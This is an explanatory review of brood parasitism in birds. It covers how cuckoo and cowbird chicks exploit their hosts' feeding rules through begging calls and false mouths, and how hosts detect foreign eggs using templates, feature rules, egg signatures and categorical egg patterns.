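A cuckoo chick makes about 5.6 calls per second, and a warbler brood makes about 3.6. If the parents judged need by ear alone and fed in proportion, they would bring the cuckoo 1.56 times as much food as the brood. They bring about the same amount because they also respond to the gape area they see, and the cuckoo has only one mouth. Its extra calls raise the feeding rate by about as much as its smaller gape area lowers it.

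One part of the cuckoo's display is therefore outside the range of an ordinary brood, but the parents respond normally to the display as a whole. The herring gulls, by contrast, preferred a model egg to their own. Kilner and her colleagues concluded that the cuckoo's begging exploits sensitivities the parents already have, and did not regard it as irresistible.

Reed warblers can bring more food for a short time, as they do when researchers enlarge their brood. Davies suggests that the cuckoo chick may not benefit from calling even faster and pushing them to a rate they have not evolved to sustain. The chick depends on the same two birds for about five weeks, and they may not be able to keep up the extra work.

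Arnon Lotem offered another reason in 1998. Parents benefit from feeding a hungry chick only until it has had about as much as it can use, so they have had no reason to evolve a response to begging more intense than their neediest and healthiest chick would produce. Four chicks can use more food than one, so parents should bring more to a brood. A cuckoo can therefore get more food by sounding like four chicks than by seeming like one extremely hungry chick.

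Honeyguide chicks, which also kill their nestmates, may do something similar. Davies cites a report that they sound like several young. Chicks of two African species receive as much food as a whole brood of host chicks, and their calls affect how much the hosts bring.

### Why warbler chicks do not call like cuckoos

Lotem's main explanation for why warbler chicks don't call as rapidly as cuckoos is that a chick in a brood has to share the extra food. Suppose that faster calling brings extra food worth B to the chick that eats it, and that the caller loses K through the energy it uses or the danger it faces. A lone cuckoo gains whenever B is greater than K. In a brood of four that shares food equally, the caller still loses K but receives only B ÷ 4, the same as each of its nestmates, so it gains only if B is greater than 4K.

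This explanation works only if parents use calls mainly to decide how much food to bring to the nest. If calling fast also made the parents choose the caller over its siblings, the caller could keep much more of the benefit. Lotem thought that other parts of the display, such as stretching, might determine which chick gets the food once it arrives, and he said experiments were needed to separate these effects.

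Lotem raised the possibility that frequent calling is also easier for a cuckoo because it begs in a squat posture, whereas a blackbird chick has to stretch its neck to compete with its siblings.

Lotem's argument allows for some dishonesty in ordinary broods. A strong chick that takes most of the food could gain from calling like a whole brood, because it would receive most of the extra food. A weak chick might also gain, even from a small share, because it is hungrier. On the standard theory of honest signalling, chicks that need less food beg less because extra begging would harm them more than the extra food would help. His calculation shows that the same call can be worth making for a chick with no nestmates but not for an equally hungry chick with three.

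### Red mouths and false mouths

The common cuckoo's red mouth had long been the favourite example of a supernormal stimulus in a parasitic chick. Noble, Davies and colleagues (1999) tested this idea in *The red gape of the nestling cuckoo (Cuculus canorus)* by reddening the mouths of the hosts' own chicks. Robins, dunnocks and reed warblers fed these chicks no more than they fed chicks with ordinary mouths.

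This is direct evidence against a special effect of red, at least when parents choose which chick to feed. It does not show whether a nest full of red mouths would make them bring more food in total. The paint is also a problem because birds can see ultraviolet light, so a painted mouth that looks convincingly red to a person may not look like a cuckoo's mouth to a warbler. Tanaka, Morimoto and colleagues (2011), in *Rethinking visual supernormal stimuli in cuckoos*, pointed out that earlier experiments had not considered how birds see.

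Horsfield's hawk-cuckoo, an Asian species, is a better example of a visual trick. Its chick also grows up alone, but it displays bare patches of wing skin the same colour as its mouth instead of sounding like several young. A chick with raised wings seems to its foster parents to have extra mouths. Keita Tanaka and Keisuke Ueda showed in 2005 that the patches lead hosts to bring food.

In the later study, Tanaka and his colleagues measured the colours of hawk-cuckoo chicks and the chicks of a host, the red-flanked bluetail. They used a model of bird vision to estimate how strongly each colour would stimulate the cells in a bird's eye and how easily the bird could tell it from other colours. The hawk-cuckoo's signals, especially the wing patches, were more visible than the bluetail chicks' mouths. The signals also differed from the mouths in hue, mainly because they reflected more ultraviolet.

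A false mouth fakes an ordinary cue, the number of open mouths in the nest. But if it is easier to see than any real mouth, it may also be supernormal. Tanaka and colleagues suggest that the exaggeration evolved because the nest is dark. They measured only the signals, so an experiment would still have to show that parents bring more food to the brighter colour than to an exact copy of a bluetail's mouth.

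### Calls suited to the host

A parasitic chick does best to copy the features of host chicks' calls that the parents respond to, and can ignore the rest. Butchart, Kilner and colleagues (2003) compared common cuckoo chicks with the young of four hosts, the reed warbler, the great reed warbler, the dunnock and the meadow pipit. The structure of the notes differed between the hosts' young but not between cuckoos reared by different hosts. The cuckoos' call rate did vary with the host. Cuckoos call faster in dunnock nests than in reed warbler nests, just as dunnock chicks call faster than reed warbler chicks.

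A cuckoo chick might inherit its call rate or develop it in the nest. Joah Madden and Davies tested this by moving young cuckoos from reed warbler nests to dunnock nests. If the chicks had inherited their calls, they should have kept calling like cuckoos raised by reed warblers. Instead, they developed the calls typical of cuckoos raised by dunnocks. They found that this adjustment increases feeding.

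Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo chicks change their calls to suit a new host. Ten Cate (2021) explains in *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds* that chicks that start out calling like young fairy-wrens come to sound like young thornbills in a thornbill nest. They have no thornbill nestmates to copy, so they may learn from the parents' reactions by repeating the calls that bring the most food.

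Training experiments show that birds can learn this way. Ten Cate describes budgerigars whose trainers gave them food whenever their calls came closer to a chosen target. The birds shifted their calls toward the target even though they had never heard it. They learned faster in a later experiment that let them hear the target.

This flexibility has limits. *Host‐Specific Vocal Similarity in Fledgling Levaillant's Cuckoos and Babblers in West Africa* (2026) reports that young cuckoos reared by brown babblers, their main host in the region, sounded like young brown babblers. Those reared by blackcap babblers mostly sounded like cuckoos from brown babbler nests, although one made a call that closely matched that of its foster species. Horsfield's bronze-cuckoos also fail to match the calls of scarlet robins, a secondary host.

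Young cuckoos may be unable to produce every host's call. It is also possible that hosts that cuckoos use less often will feed a chick whatever it sounds like, in which case the chick would gain nothing by changing its call. A poor match is evidence of failed mimicry only if the parents bring less food because of it.

### Cowbirds among their hosts' young

A cowbird chick usually shares the nest with other chicks, so it has to compete with them for food. In a 1998 study of brown-headed cowbirds in yellow warbler nests, Gabriela Lichtenstein and Spencer Sealy concluded that competition between nestlings, not a supernormal stimulus, explained the cowbirds' success. Yellow warblers are much smaller than cowbirds, so the cowbird is usually the largest chick and reaches highest.

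Dearborn and Lichtenstein, in *Begging Behaviour and Host Exploitation in Parasitic Cowbirds*, explain how cowbird chicks build up a size advantage. Cowbirds tend to hatch early and can double their weight in their first 24 hours. A parent that favours large chicks then helps the cowbird stay ahead. The cowbird only has to behave as a large host chick would.

Dearborn (1998) found no evidence that novel begging behaviour helped cowbirds get food in indigo bunting nests. Some cowbirds fluttered their wings as they begged, but the buntings appeared to ignore this. His results did suggest that a bunting chick could also get more food by exaggerating its ordinary begging. He suggested that the risk of attracting predators might limit such exaggeration.

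Size can determine which chick gets fed even when all the chicks beg equally. *Brood parasites may use gape size constraints to exploit provisioning rules* (2011) describes an experiment in which a great tit chick shared a nest with smaller blue tits. When parents brought large prey, they often offered it to a small chick and then took it back. They had first offered a blue tit 17 per cent of the prey that the great tit received. A large parasite may therefore benefit from parents' sensible habit of moving food from a chick that cannot swallow it to one that can.

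Cowbird chicks often do badly among larger chicks, although they should do well there if they relied on a supernormal call. Shiny cowbirds, for example, fare poorly in the nests of rufous-bellied thrushes. Brown-headed cowbirds also do worse with northern cardinals than with red-winged blackbirds. The adults of these last three species are similar in size, but a newly hatched cardinal weighs 3.5 grams, while a newly hatched cowbird or red-winged blackbird weighs about 2.3 grams.

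That last difference may have causes other than competition. Dearborn and Lichtenstein note that the blackbird is more closely related to the cowbird, so its young may beg more like cowbirds. Blackbird parents may also prefer the cowbird's mouth colour. In either case, the cowbird would benefit from resembling the host's chicks, which is closer to forgery than to a supernormal effect.

Host young compete with the cowbird for food, but Kilner, Madden and Mark Hauber found that parents also bring more food when host young are present. Whether a cowbird gains overall depends on its share. Suppose parents make 10 trips an hour to a lone cowbird and 18 to a cowbird with two host chicks. The cowbird does better with the host chicks only if it takes food on more than 10 of the 18 trips, or about 56 per cent.

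Kilner told Sridhar that this is why cowbirds do not throw out the host's young. She thought a common cuckoo, which is much larger than its host's chicks, would probably starve if it had to share food with them. In her view, a parasite must either draw in all the food by itself or lose some to nestmates, so neither kind of parasite gets as much as one might expect.

The benefit does not appear in every host. Dearborn and a colleague found that cowbirds in indigo bunting nests grew equally well with or without bunting chicks, but markedly more slowly with a second cowbird. Buntings bring much more food to parasitised broods, so the young cowbirds may have gained about as much from the extra food as they lost to their nestmates.

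Cowbirds' intense begging may also be partly honest. Parasites have no relatives in the nest to harm by begging hard, but Lichtenstein and Dearborn (2004) point out that they might also need more food. A fast-growing cowbird among small host chicks could be the hungriest chick in the nest. Dearborn and Lichtenstein conclude that cowbird begging can reflect the chick's need, which makes it less clearly a trick than the common cuckoo's imitation of a brood.

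### Playing parasites' calls to other birds

A supernormal call should work even on birds that have never encountered the parasite. Rosalyn Gloag and Alex Kacelnik played shiny cowbird calls to house wrens, which are hosts, and to great tits, which are not, and both species brought more food. The increase might have been a normal response to extra begging, since great tits also feed their young more when researchers play the calls of ordinary great tit chicks. But the study of Levaillant's cuckoos cites the experiment as evidence that parents may favour features that their own young lack. If that interpretation is right, the experiment is among the better evidence for a supernormal call and for the hidden preferences that the manipulation view proposes.

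In another experiment, red-winged blackbirds brought more food in response to common cuckoo calls than to cowbird calls. These blackbirds live in North America, well outside the cuckoo's normal breeding range, so they are unlikely to have evolved a response to its chicks. The result does not show whether the cuckoo's call is a supernormal stimulus or imitates the calls of a whole brood, because a bird that feeds according to the number of calls would also bring more food to a faster caller.

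Barn swallows responded differently. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, played recordings at nests in north-eastern China, where cuckoos rarely use swallows as hosts. They expected cuckoo calls to increase feeding. At each nest they filmed the parents for an hour with a silent loudspeaker, then played the calls of swallow chicks and of cuckoo chicks from Oriental reed warbler nests for an hour each, in random order. In 2023 they added the calls of a cuckoo that had grown up in a swallow nest.

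Neither kind of cuckoo call increased feeding. Male swallows made fewer trips during both kinds than during silence or swallow calls. Females made fewer trips only during the calls of cuckoos from warbler nests.

The cuckoo recordings were somewhat quieter than the swallow recordings. This might explain why they had less effect than swallow calls, but not why males fed their chicks less during these recordings than during silence. The result for swallow-reared cuckoos is less secure because the researchers recorded all of their calls on a mobile phone from a single chick, which was older than the others.

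Swallow calls also did not reliably change feeding. The males responded differently to them than to silence when the researchers combined all three years, but not when they analysed 2023 separately from the two earlier seasons. Barn swallows may pay less attention to extra calls than reed warblers do, or the recordings may not have sounded like the swallows' own hungry young. Either possibility weakens the experiment as a test of whether a cuckoo's call is better than an ordinary one.

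Even so, the experiment is evidence against the idea that the cuckoo's begging call makes every songbird bring more food. It also shows that the reed warblers' feeding rule does not apply to every host, since a parent that made more trips when it heard more calls would have responded to the cuckoo. The experiment is weaker evidence about whether swallows can rear a cuckoo, because the swallows heard a strange call while looking at their own brood. Cuckoo chicks do sometimes survive to leave swallow nests.

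### How much begging reveals about hunger

The idea that cuckoos forge an honest signal assumes that ordinary begging contains useful information. In *Effectiveness of multi-component, dynamic begging displays as honest signals of nestling hunger*, Redondo and Parejo-Pulido (2026) measured how much information begging contains in spotless starlings nesting in boxes in central Spain. They filmed 24 wild broods, scored 934 feedings, and tested chicks in a laboratory 30, 60 and 90 minutes after a meal.

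In the wild broods, hungrier chicks begged sooner and stretched higher, but chicks with very different needs often looked alike. On average, the times since the last meal overlapped by about 76 per cent between postures. Posture and calling together reduced a parent's uncertainty about how long a chick had gone without food by less than 5 per cent.

The laboratory figures show that a chick's posture can be related to how long it has waited and still be a poor guide to that time. Chicks reached full stretch in 19 per cent of displays after 30 minutes, 36 per cent after 60 and 48 per cent after 90. If a parent knows only that the three periods are equally likely, seeing a chick at full stretch raises the probability that the chick has waited 90 minutes from 33 per cent to 48 ÷ (19 + 36 + 48), or about 47 per cent. A parent that guessed 90 minutes would still be wrong more than half the time.

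Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. With three equally likely periods, the uncertainty is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Knowing whether the chick reached full stretch reduces it by 3 per cent on average, to about 1.54 bits.

On average, the parents handed over food less than four seconds after entering the nest box. Begging displays in the laboratory lasted about 13 seconds, so the parents did not wait for the better information a full display might have given them. They favoured the chick that begged first, however high it stretched. Posture mattered more for chicks that started later.

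Redondo and Parejo-Pulido suggest that chicks at several levels of hunger give the same signal, which biologists call pooling, so parents can distinguish only extreme cases. Some parts of the display may also serve mainly to attract attention. Begging can be honest in either case, but parents cannot tell from it exactly how hungry each chick is, although the best-known models of honest signalling assume they can.

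A parent that relies on a few coarse cues could be easy for a parasite to exploit. If begging first were usually enough, a chick would not need to imitate a detailed hunger signal or offer a stimulus beyond the natural range. The starling study did not test this, since it involved no parasites. It also measured how well a parent could judge one chick's hunger, while the common cuckoo's calls mislead reed warblers mainly about how many chicks they have to feed. Begging may be a much better guide to brood size than to the hunger of any one chick.

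## How hosts recognise a foreign egg and how parasites pass the test

Parents respond to begging chicks within seconds, using coarse cues, but a host has days to examine a foreign egg and can usually compare it with its own eggs. Hosts still keep some foreign eggs and throw out some of their own, and a change that reduces one error usually increases the other. How far a host can reduce both errors depends on which egg features it responds to and how eggs vary between females.

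### The odd egg and the learned template

A host could identify a foreign egg by picking out whichever egg is in the minority. Biologists call this recognition by discordancy, and it does not require the bird to know what its own eggs look like. Alternatively, the bird could compare each egg with a template, an internal standard for how its own eggs look. *Reject the odd egg* (2014), a study of small Asian songbirds called parrotbills, describes both hypotheses and notes that a template could be innate, learned or both.

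A host might reject the egg that is outnumbered in the clutch, or any egg that looks unlike its own. At most parasitised nests the two rules give the same result, because a single badly matched cuckoo egg fits both. Researchers can separate them only by changing the make-up of the clutch. In the 1920s Bernhard Rensch replaced a garden warbler's first three eggs with those of another songbird. The warbler then laid a fourth egg and threw it out. She may have rejected it because it was the odd one, or she may have been a first-time breeder that had learned the three foreign eggs as her own.

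Stephen Rothstein reduced this ambiguity in the 1970s by testing birds that had finished laying, and so had already seen their own eggs. He swapped eggs until the foreign ones outnumbered the bird's own. A bird that rejected whichever type was rarer would have thrown out its own egg. Grey catbirds removed the foreign eggs instead, so they must have had a template.

It is less clear how a catbird acquires its template. At one nest where cowbird eggs had replaced the whole clutch, the parents removed one of their own eggs, as they would if they had learned to recognise the cowbird eggs as theirs. One nest is weak evidence, and few other observations show such mislearning directly.

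Later experiments on American robins also count against the odd-egg rule. *Egg recognition and cowbird egg ejection behavior* (2012) reports that robins threw out every cowbird egg at 51 of 57 nests, and took no longer to do so when cowbird eggs outnumbered their own. The robins responded more strongly as the share of cowbird eggs rose, on a measure that combined how often and how soon they acted. The odd-egg rule predicts the opposite. They also responded more strongly later in the season, perhaps because they had learned what their own eggs look like during a first nesting attempt.

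The biologist Mark Hauber coloured warblers' own eggs with highlighter pens, in some nests leaving no normal egg for comparison. According to Nautilus' *How Birds Spot a Fraud and Choose the Right Gender*, the birds threw out a single orange egg about 75 per cent of the time. When all five eggs were orange, they threw out at least one in more than half of the nests. Since no egg was the odd one out, these warblers must have been comparing the eggs with something they remembered or had inherited. Normal eggs in the nest may still help, because warblers with five orange eggs were less likely to reject any than warblers with only one orange egg, even though they had five chances to do so.

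If hosts recognised a foreign egg by comparing it with the rest of the clutch, a more varied clutch should make it harder to pick out. Croston and Hauber (2015), in *Experimental Shifts in Intraclutch Egg Color Variation Do Not Affect Egg Rejection*, changed how much egg colour varied within the clutches of a cowbird host and found no effect on rejection. The cowbird's eggs do not mimic this host's, so the host may not need to compare them closely. A host whose parasite lays closely matching eggs might respond differently.

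### Differences that hosts ignore

A bird with a template may still accept an egg that does not match it exactly. Rothstein reported in 1982 that American robins would tolerate an egg that differed from their own in one feature but not in two. Cowbird eggs differ in three, since they are smaller, pale and spotted, while robin eggs are large, blue-green and plain.

In *Which egg features predict egg rejection responses in American robins?*, Luro, Igic and colleagues (2018) repeated most of this work. They made eight types of plaster egg, covering every combination of size (robin or cowbird), colour (blue-green or beige) and pattern (plain or spotted). They put one egg in each of 125 nests, counted it as rejected if it disappeared within five days, and combined the results with Rothstein's 93 trials. Robins accepted every robin-sized, plain, blue-green egg and rejected every cowbird-sized,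 spotted, beige one. They were more likely to reject eggs that differed from their own in two or more features than eggs that differed in one.

The two-feature rule is a tendency and not a strict requirement, because robins often rejected models that differed from their own eggs in only one feature. They rejected 68 per cent of models that differed only in having spots, 37 per cent of those that differed only in colour and 16 per cent of those that differed only in being too small. Rothstein's robins accepted all eight of the large, plain, pale eggs he gave them, but he painted these white, whereas Luro and colleagues used a beige matched to the light reflected from real cowbird eggs.

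A tendency to reject only eggs that differ in at least two features would help a robin avoid throwing out its own eggs, which vary in size and colour. Suppose that one in 20 of a robin's eggs was unusually small and, independently, one in 20 was unusually pale. A robin that rejected an egg for either reason would throw out 1 − 0.95², or nearly 10 per cent, of its own eggs. If it required both, it would throw out 0.05², or one in 400. Cowbird eggs differ from robin eggs in size, colour and spotting, so the robin would still reject them. But if a cowbird evolved blue-green, spotless eggs, they would differ only in size, and the robin would usually accept them.

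The direction in which a foreign egg's colour differs from that of the host's own eggs can matter as much as the size of the difference. In *Egg discrimination along a gradient of natural variation in eggshell coloration*, Hanley, Grim and colleagues (2017) painted some model eggs in colours from blue-green to brown, the natural range of birds' eggs, and others in colours from green to purple, outside that range. They put one model in each of 82 European blackbird nests and 52 American robin nests. If the birds responded to the total difference in colour, they should have rejected brown and blue eggs equally often when both differed equally from their own.

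Robins rejected 78 per cent of model eggs that were browner than their own and almost none that were bluer. Blackbirds had a much weaker preference for bluer eggs, rejecting 87 per cent of browner models and 66 per cent of bluer ones. They rejected most models of any colour, possibly because the models lacked the spots of a blackbird's egg. Whether an egg was greener or more purple had no clear effect on either species.

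An aversion to brown eggs is useful to a robin because cowbird eggs are browner than its own. It lets the robin reject the eggs of its one common parasite without risking the rejection of its own bluest eggs. Such an aversion conflicts with Rothstein's conclusion that robins reject whatever differs from their own eggs and are not specially sensitive to cowbird eggs.

*Geographical Variation in Egg Rejection by Azure‐Winged Magpies (Cyanopica cyanus) Across China* found that azure-winged magpies rejected red and blue model eggs at similarly high rates. The same study lists barn swallows and green-backed tits among hosts that tolerate brown or reddish eggs more readily. In *Contrasting effects of egg size and appearance on egg recognition and rejection*, Oriental reed warblers recognised plain pale blue models as foreign less often than spotted models that imitated their own eggs, although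 the researchers had expected the reverse.

Each of these rules would let a different kind of foreign egg through, and would put different eggs of the host's own at risk.

| Host's rule | Foreign egg it would keep | Own egg it would discard |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the egg in the minority | One of several similar foreign eggs that outnumber the host's | Its only egg among foreign ones |
| Reject eggs unlike a template | A close match, or an egg the host has learned as its own | An unusual one |
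| Reject eggs that differ in two features | One that differs in a single feature | One that is unusual in two ways |
| Reject eggs browner than its own | A bluer one, however different | An unusually brown one |

### Measuring a match through a bird's eyes

Biologists judge how closely a parasite's egg matches the host's by modelling what the host would see, as they do with the hawk-cuckoo's wing patches. Birds have four types of colour-detecting cell, called cones, whereas people have three.

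Spottiswoode and Stevens (2012), in *Host-Parasite Arms Races and Rapid Changes in Bird Egg Appearance*, modelled how birds see the eggs of an African songbird, the tawny-flanked prinia, and its parasite, the cuckoo-finch. They measured how much light each eggshell reflected at every wavelength, then combined this with the light reaching the nest and the sensitivity of each type of cone to predict how a bird's eye would respond to the shell. They then allowed for random noise in the cones and expressed the colour difference between two eggs in "just noticeable differences". At a value of one, a bird could barely tell the colours apart in ideal conditions.

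Nobody had measured the cones of prinias, so Spottiswoode and Stevens used those of the blue tit. They checked the results against the zebra finch, a distant relative of the blue tit, and found almost no difference.

Markings need a separate method. The researchers used software to split a photograph of each egg into seven images, each showing markings in a different size range. From these they calculated which size was most common, how much it dominated and how strongly the markings contrasted with the shell. They also measured how much of the egg the markings covered and whether they clustered at one end, using methods that Mary Caswell Stoddard and Martin Stevens had applied to another parasite and its hosts. These measures describe the markings objectively, but no one knows how large a difference a bird would notice.

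The egg features that researchers measure only partly predict whether hosts will reject an egg. In *How to evade a coevolving brood parasite*, differences in colour and markings together explained about 27 per cent of the variation in whether prinias rejected an egg, over 125 trials. The prinias may have used features that the researchers did not measure, or individual birds may differ in how readily they reject eggs.

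### What drives the match

The common cuckoo's eggs most closely match those of the most discriminating hosts. Davies reports that most European hosts reject badly matched eggs, and that the cuckoos using these hosts lay reasonably good imitations. Cuckoos that use the dunnock, which rejects nothing, lay eggs that don't match its own in colour. Researchers found a similar relationship in Japan. This pattern would be expected if host rejection removes the worst imitations in each generation.

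Cuckoos themselves might also select for eggs that match the host's. If two females lay in one nest, the first chick to hatch throws out the other's egg, so the second female would benefit from removing the first one's egg before laying. An egg that resembled the host's would be harder for her to find. Michael and Lesley Brooker proposed this to explain why Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo lays excellent imitations in Australia, even though they found no hosts there that rejected badly matched eggs. The shining bronze-cuckoo lays dark eggs, which are hard to see inside its hosts' domed nests and so might escape removal by a rival.

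Davies found little support for the Brookers' idea in the common cuckoo. Females that laid in nests already holding a cuckoo egg showed no clear tendency to remove it. With model eggs, they tended to remove good imitations and leave bad ones, the opposite of the prediction, although the sample was small. A second cuckoo visited only 14 per cent of parasitised nests at his study site, so even cuckoos that could always find a rival's egg would have had a limited effect. The reed warblers there, by contrast, rejected 69 per cent of badly matched eggs. Great spotted cuckoos in Europe and Jacobin cuckoos in India also lay good imitations, and neither removes an egg when it lays. The Brookers' idea could still be right for Australia, but someone would have to show that cuckoos there choose which egg to take.

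Hosts can also recognise a foreign egg by when it appears. Reed warblers reject even a well-matched model egg if they have not begun to lay. They need no template of their own eggs to do this, because any egg that appears before they lay must be foreign. However closely its egg matches the host's, a cuckoo can pass this test only by laying after the host has begun.

### How cuckoos inherit their egg types

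A male cuckoo may mate with several females that each use a different host. If a daughter inherited her egg colour from both parents, she might lay eggs that matched those of no host. Biologists suggested as early as the 1930s that the genes for egg colour pass only through females.

Birds have a chromosome, the W, that passes only from mother to daughter, because females carry one Z and one W whereas males carry two Zs. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy from food, have their own DNA, which also comes from the mother.

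*Ancient origin and maternal inheritance of blue cuckoo eggs* reported the first unambiguous evidence that common cuckoos inherit egg colour from their mothers. Females that lay blue eggs belong to a maternal line about 2.6 million years old, but the DNA they inherit from both parents is indistinguishable from that of other common cuckoos. Blue eggs seem to have originated in Asia and spread west as these females bred with European males.

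In the fullest study so far, *Genomic architecture of egg mimicry and its consequences for speciation*, Merondun, Fossøy and colleagues (2025) compared the genomes of 298 common cuckoos and 50 oriental cuckoos, a related Asian species, covering 15 egg types. In the common cuckoo, background colour depended mainly on DNA from the mother, while spots and blotches depended more on genes from both parents. The oriental cuckoos all laid whitish-green eggs that differed only in their markings. According to the Max Planck Institute for Biological Intelligence's *Cuckoos* (2025), the researchers found no maternal inheritance of egg appearance in that species.

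Merondun and colleagues also found that a gene moved long ago from an ordinary chromosome to the W chromosome. The gene helps assemble part of the machinery that mitochondria use to release energy. Mitochondria also help make haem, and eggshell pigments come from the same chemical pathway, so the gene might affect egg colour. Merondun and colleagues call this link tentative.

This division of inheritance suits the cuckoo fairly well. Luro and colleagues conclude that background colour generally matters most in whether hosts reject an egg. A daughter inherits this colour almost unchanged from her mother, so she can mate with any male without endangering the match in her daughters' eggs.

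Maternal inheritance has a drawback. Genes from two parents can combine in new ways in every generation, but the W chromosome changes mostly through mutation. A line of cuckoos may therefore be slow to respond if its host's eggs change. The University of Cambridge's *Scientists crack egg forging evolutionary puzzle* reports that cuckoo-finches also inherit their egg mimicry through the W chromosome, and their hosts' eggs do change.

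### Eggs as signatures

A host can make her eggs harder to mimic by laying eggs unlike those of her neighbours. An egg signature is a colour and pattern that differs between females of a species but stays the same throughout each female's life. A parasite cannot match every female's eggs with one type of egg, and a host is less likely to reject her own eggs by mistake because they all look alike.

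The tawny-flanked prinia has perhaps the most varied eggs of any bird. Females lay white, blue, brick-red or olive-green eggs, with many kinds of markings. Cuckoo-finches as a group lay a similar range, but each female lays only one type and succeeds when it happens to match the host's eggs. Spottiswoode and Stevens found no sign that females choose prinia nests with matching eggs. Egg types were also scattered at random across the study site, so a female could not improve her chances by staying in one area.

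Signatures should keep changing through negative frequency-dependent selection, in which a type does better when it is rare. If most prinias lay red eggs, cuckoo-finches with red eggs succeed most often and become common, which puts red-egged prinias at greatest risk. A prinia with olive eggs is safer because few parasites match her, so olive eggs spread until parasites with olive eggs begin to succeed too.

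Spottiswoode and Stevens looked for such changes in southern Zambia. They compared eggs from 2007 to 2009 with a private collection from the same area, most of it from the 1970s and 1980s. The eggs in the collection were empty, so they also measured 34 fresh eggs before and after blowing out the contents. They found no change that a bird would be likely to notice.

In a few decades, the range of egg colours in both prinias and cuckoo-finches grew to nearly four times its earlier size, after the researchers allowed for different sample sizes. Olive eggs became much more common among prinias, and blue replaced red as the main egg colour among cuckoo-finches.

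Cuckoo-finch eggs from the old collection matched old prinia eggs better than recent cuckoo-finch eggs did. Recent cuckoo-finch eggs also matched recent prinia eggs better than the old ones did, but this difference was small and usually disappeared when the samples were of equal size. Parasite and host eggs matched more closely overall in the past, which suggests that the hosts have been diversifying faster than the parasites can follow. That would fit the limits of inheritance through the W chromosome, although the study did not test this.

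Prinia eggs came to vary more in how much of the shell the markings covered, but less in the size of the markings. Cuckoo-finch eggs matched them better than before in some features and worse in others. The evidence that the two species are driving each other's changes is only suggestive, because it covers just two periods and includes only 30 old cuckoo-finch eggs. But other explanations would have to account for why both species' egg colours diversified together.

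### Drongos and near-perfect forgeries

The strongest test of signatures is a parasite whose eggs, taken together, are almost indistinguishable from its host's. In *When perfection isn't enough*, Lund, Dixit and colleagues (2023) studied such a case in Zambia, where the African cuckoo lays in the nests of the fork-tailed drongo. Both species lay white to reddish-brown eggs that are plain, speckled or blotched. The average egg colours of the two species differed by only 0.12 just noticeable differences. A statistical program using colour and markings assigned about two-thirds of the eggs to the right species, compared with half expected by chance. The researchers sometimes missed a cuckoo egg until it hatched.

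A drongo can notice that a particular egg is unlike its own. A fixed rule such as "reject eggs with larger blotches" would work poorly, because cuckoo eggs do not consistently have larger blotches than drongo eggs.

Lund and colleagues tested how closely drongos judge eggs by replacing one egg in each of 114 nests with another drongo's egg, usually choosing one that looked similar. The owners rejected 76 of the foreign eggs. The best predictor of rejection was the overall difference in markings, which combined several features. This suggests that drongos respond to whichever feature distinguishes a particular foreign egg from their own. In six experiments a drongo threw out one of its own eggs, and in four of these it kept the foreign one.

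Lund and colleagues then used these results to simulate 1,000 pairings of a random cuckoo egg with a random drongo nest, and predicted that drongos would reject 93.7 per cent of the cuckoo eggs. When they assumed that every drongo laid the average drongo egg and every cuckoo the average cuckoo egg, the predicted rejection rate fell to 35.9 per cent. Most of the drongos' protection therefore comes from the differences between females' eggs.

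The 93.7 per cent rejection rate is a simulation's prediction from 28 cuckoo eggs, not an observed rate. It is also hard to reconcile with the 17.3 per cent of drongo nests in which the researchers found a cuckoo egg. Even if a cuckoo laid once in every nest, only about 6 per cent of nests would keep an egg at that rejection rate. Either drongos had yet to reject many of the eggs that the researchers found, or they reject fewer than the simulation predicts.

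If the prediction is right, a female African cuckoo that laid 20 eggs in a season would have 1.26 accepted (20 × 0.063). Only about a fifth of drongo nests survive to fledging, so she would produce about one fledgling every four years. African cuckoos are nevertheless fairly common. Lund and colleagues suggest that they may live long enough to make up for the low success rate, or that cuckoos from areas with less discriminating drongos replenish the population.

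### Eggs that fall into categories

Signatures make each host's eggs distinctive, but the host still faces a trade-off between rejecting its own eggs and accepting foreign ones. A prinia's own eggs differ slightly from one another, and some foreign eggs differ from them just as little.

*Categorical identity signatures can reduce host error rates during brood parasitism* (Dixit, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a host that seems to do better on both errors. This host, the zitting cisticola, is another small songbird that cuckoo-finches parasitise in southern Zambia. Its eggs have a blue or white background, and their markings are either small speckles or large blotches, and either pale or dark. No female lays eggs with dark blotches, so there are six categories instead of eight. Measurements confirmed that the eggs cluster around two values in each of these three features, with few in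 between, whereas prinia eggs vary continuously.

Dixit and colleagues replaced one egg in each of 90 cisticola nests with an egg from another cisticola. The owners rejected 51 of the 52 eggs that differed from their own in at least one of three categories, and accepted 35 of the 38 that matched in all three. They almost always acted within a day, whereas the other hosts sometimes took several. A cisticola threw out its own egg only once.

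The cisticolas wrongly accepted a foreign egg in 36 of 90 trials, or 40 per cent, which is not much better than the roughly 50 per cent in the three other cuckoo-finch hosts tested. But the experiment was unusually difficult for the cisticolas because, given the eggs available, 42 per cent of the foreign eggs belonged to the same category as the nest owner's own eggs. With six equally common categories, a random egg would match only one time in six, or 17 per cent.

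The researchers corrected for this by combining measurements of real cuckoo-finch eggs with a statistical model of how each host responds. They estimated that zitting cisticolas would accept 15.2 per cent of the parasite's eggs and prinias 34.7 per cent. A simpler calculation gives a similar result for the cisticolas. If one foreign egg in six matches and the birds behave as they did in the experiment, they should accept (1/6 × 35/38) + (5/6 × 1/52), or about 17 per cent.

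The evidence on false rejection is less consistent. The model predicted that a cisticola would reject one of its own eggs 11.0 per cent of the time, but this happened only once in 90 trials. The predicted rate was the lowest of the four species, though only slightly lower than that of the croaking cisticola, whose eggs vary partly in categories. The model treats each feature as a continuous measurement, so it may overstate the risk of false rejection for a bird that ignores small differences.

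### Why categories loosen the trade-off

Dixit and colleagues used simulations to show how this could happen. They created two populations of hosts whose eggs had the same average and overall spread in one feature. In one population most eggs were close to the average, and in the other they formed two separate clusters. Parasites laid the same range of eggs as their hosts.

A host that becomes more tolerant, accepting eggs that differ slightly more from her own, makes fewer false rejections. In the continuous population, each increase in tolerance also leads her to accept more parasitic eggs. In the clustered population, a host in the lower cluster at first accepts hardly any more parasitic eggs, because few eggs of any kind fall in the gap between the clusters. False acceptances rise sharply only when her tolerance reaches the upper cluster. A host whose threshold falls in the gap can therefore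 tolerate variation in her own eggs and still reject most foreign ones.

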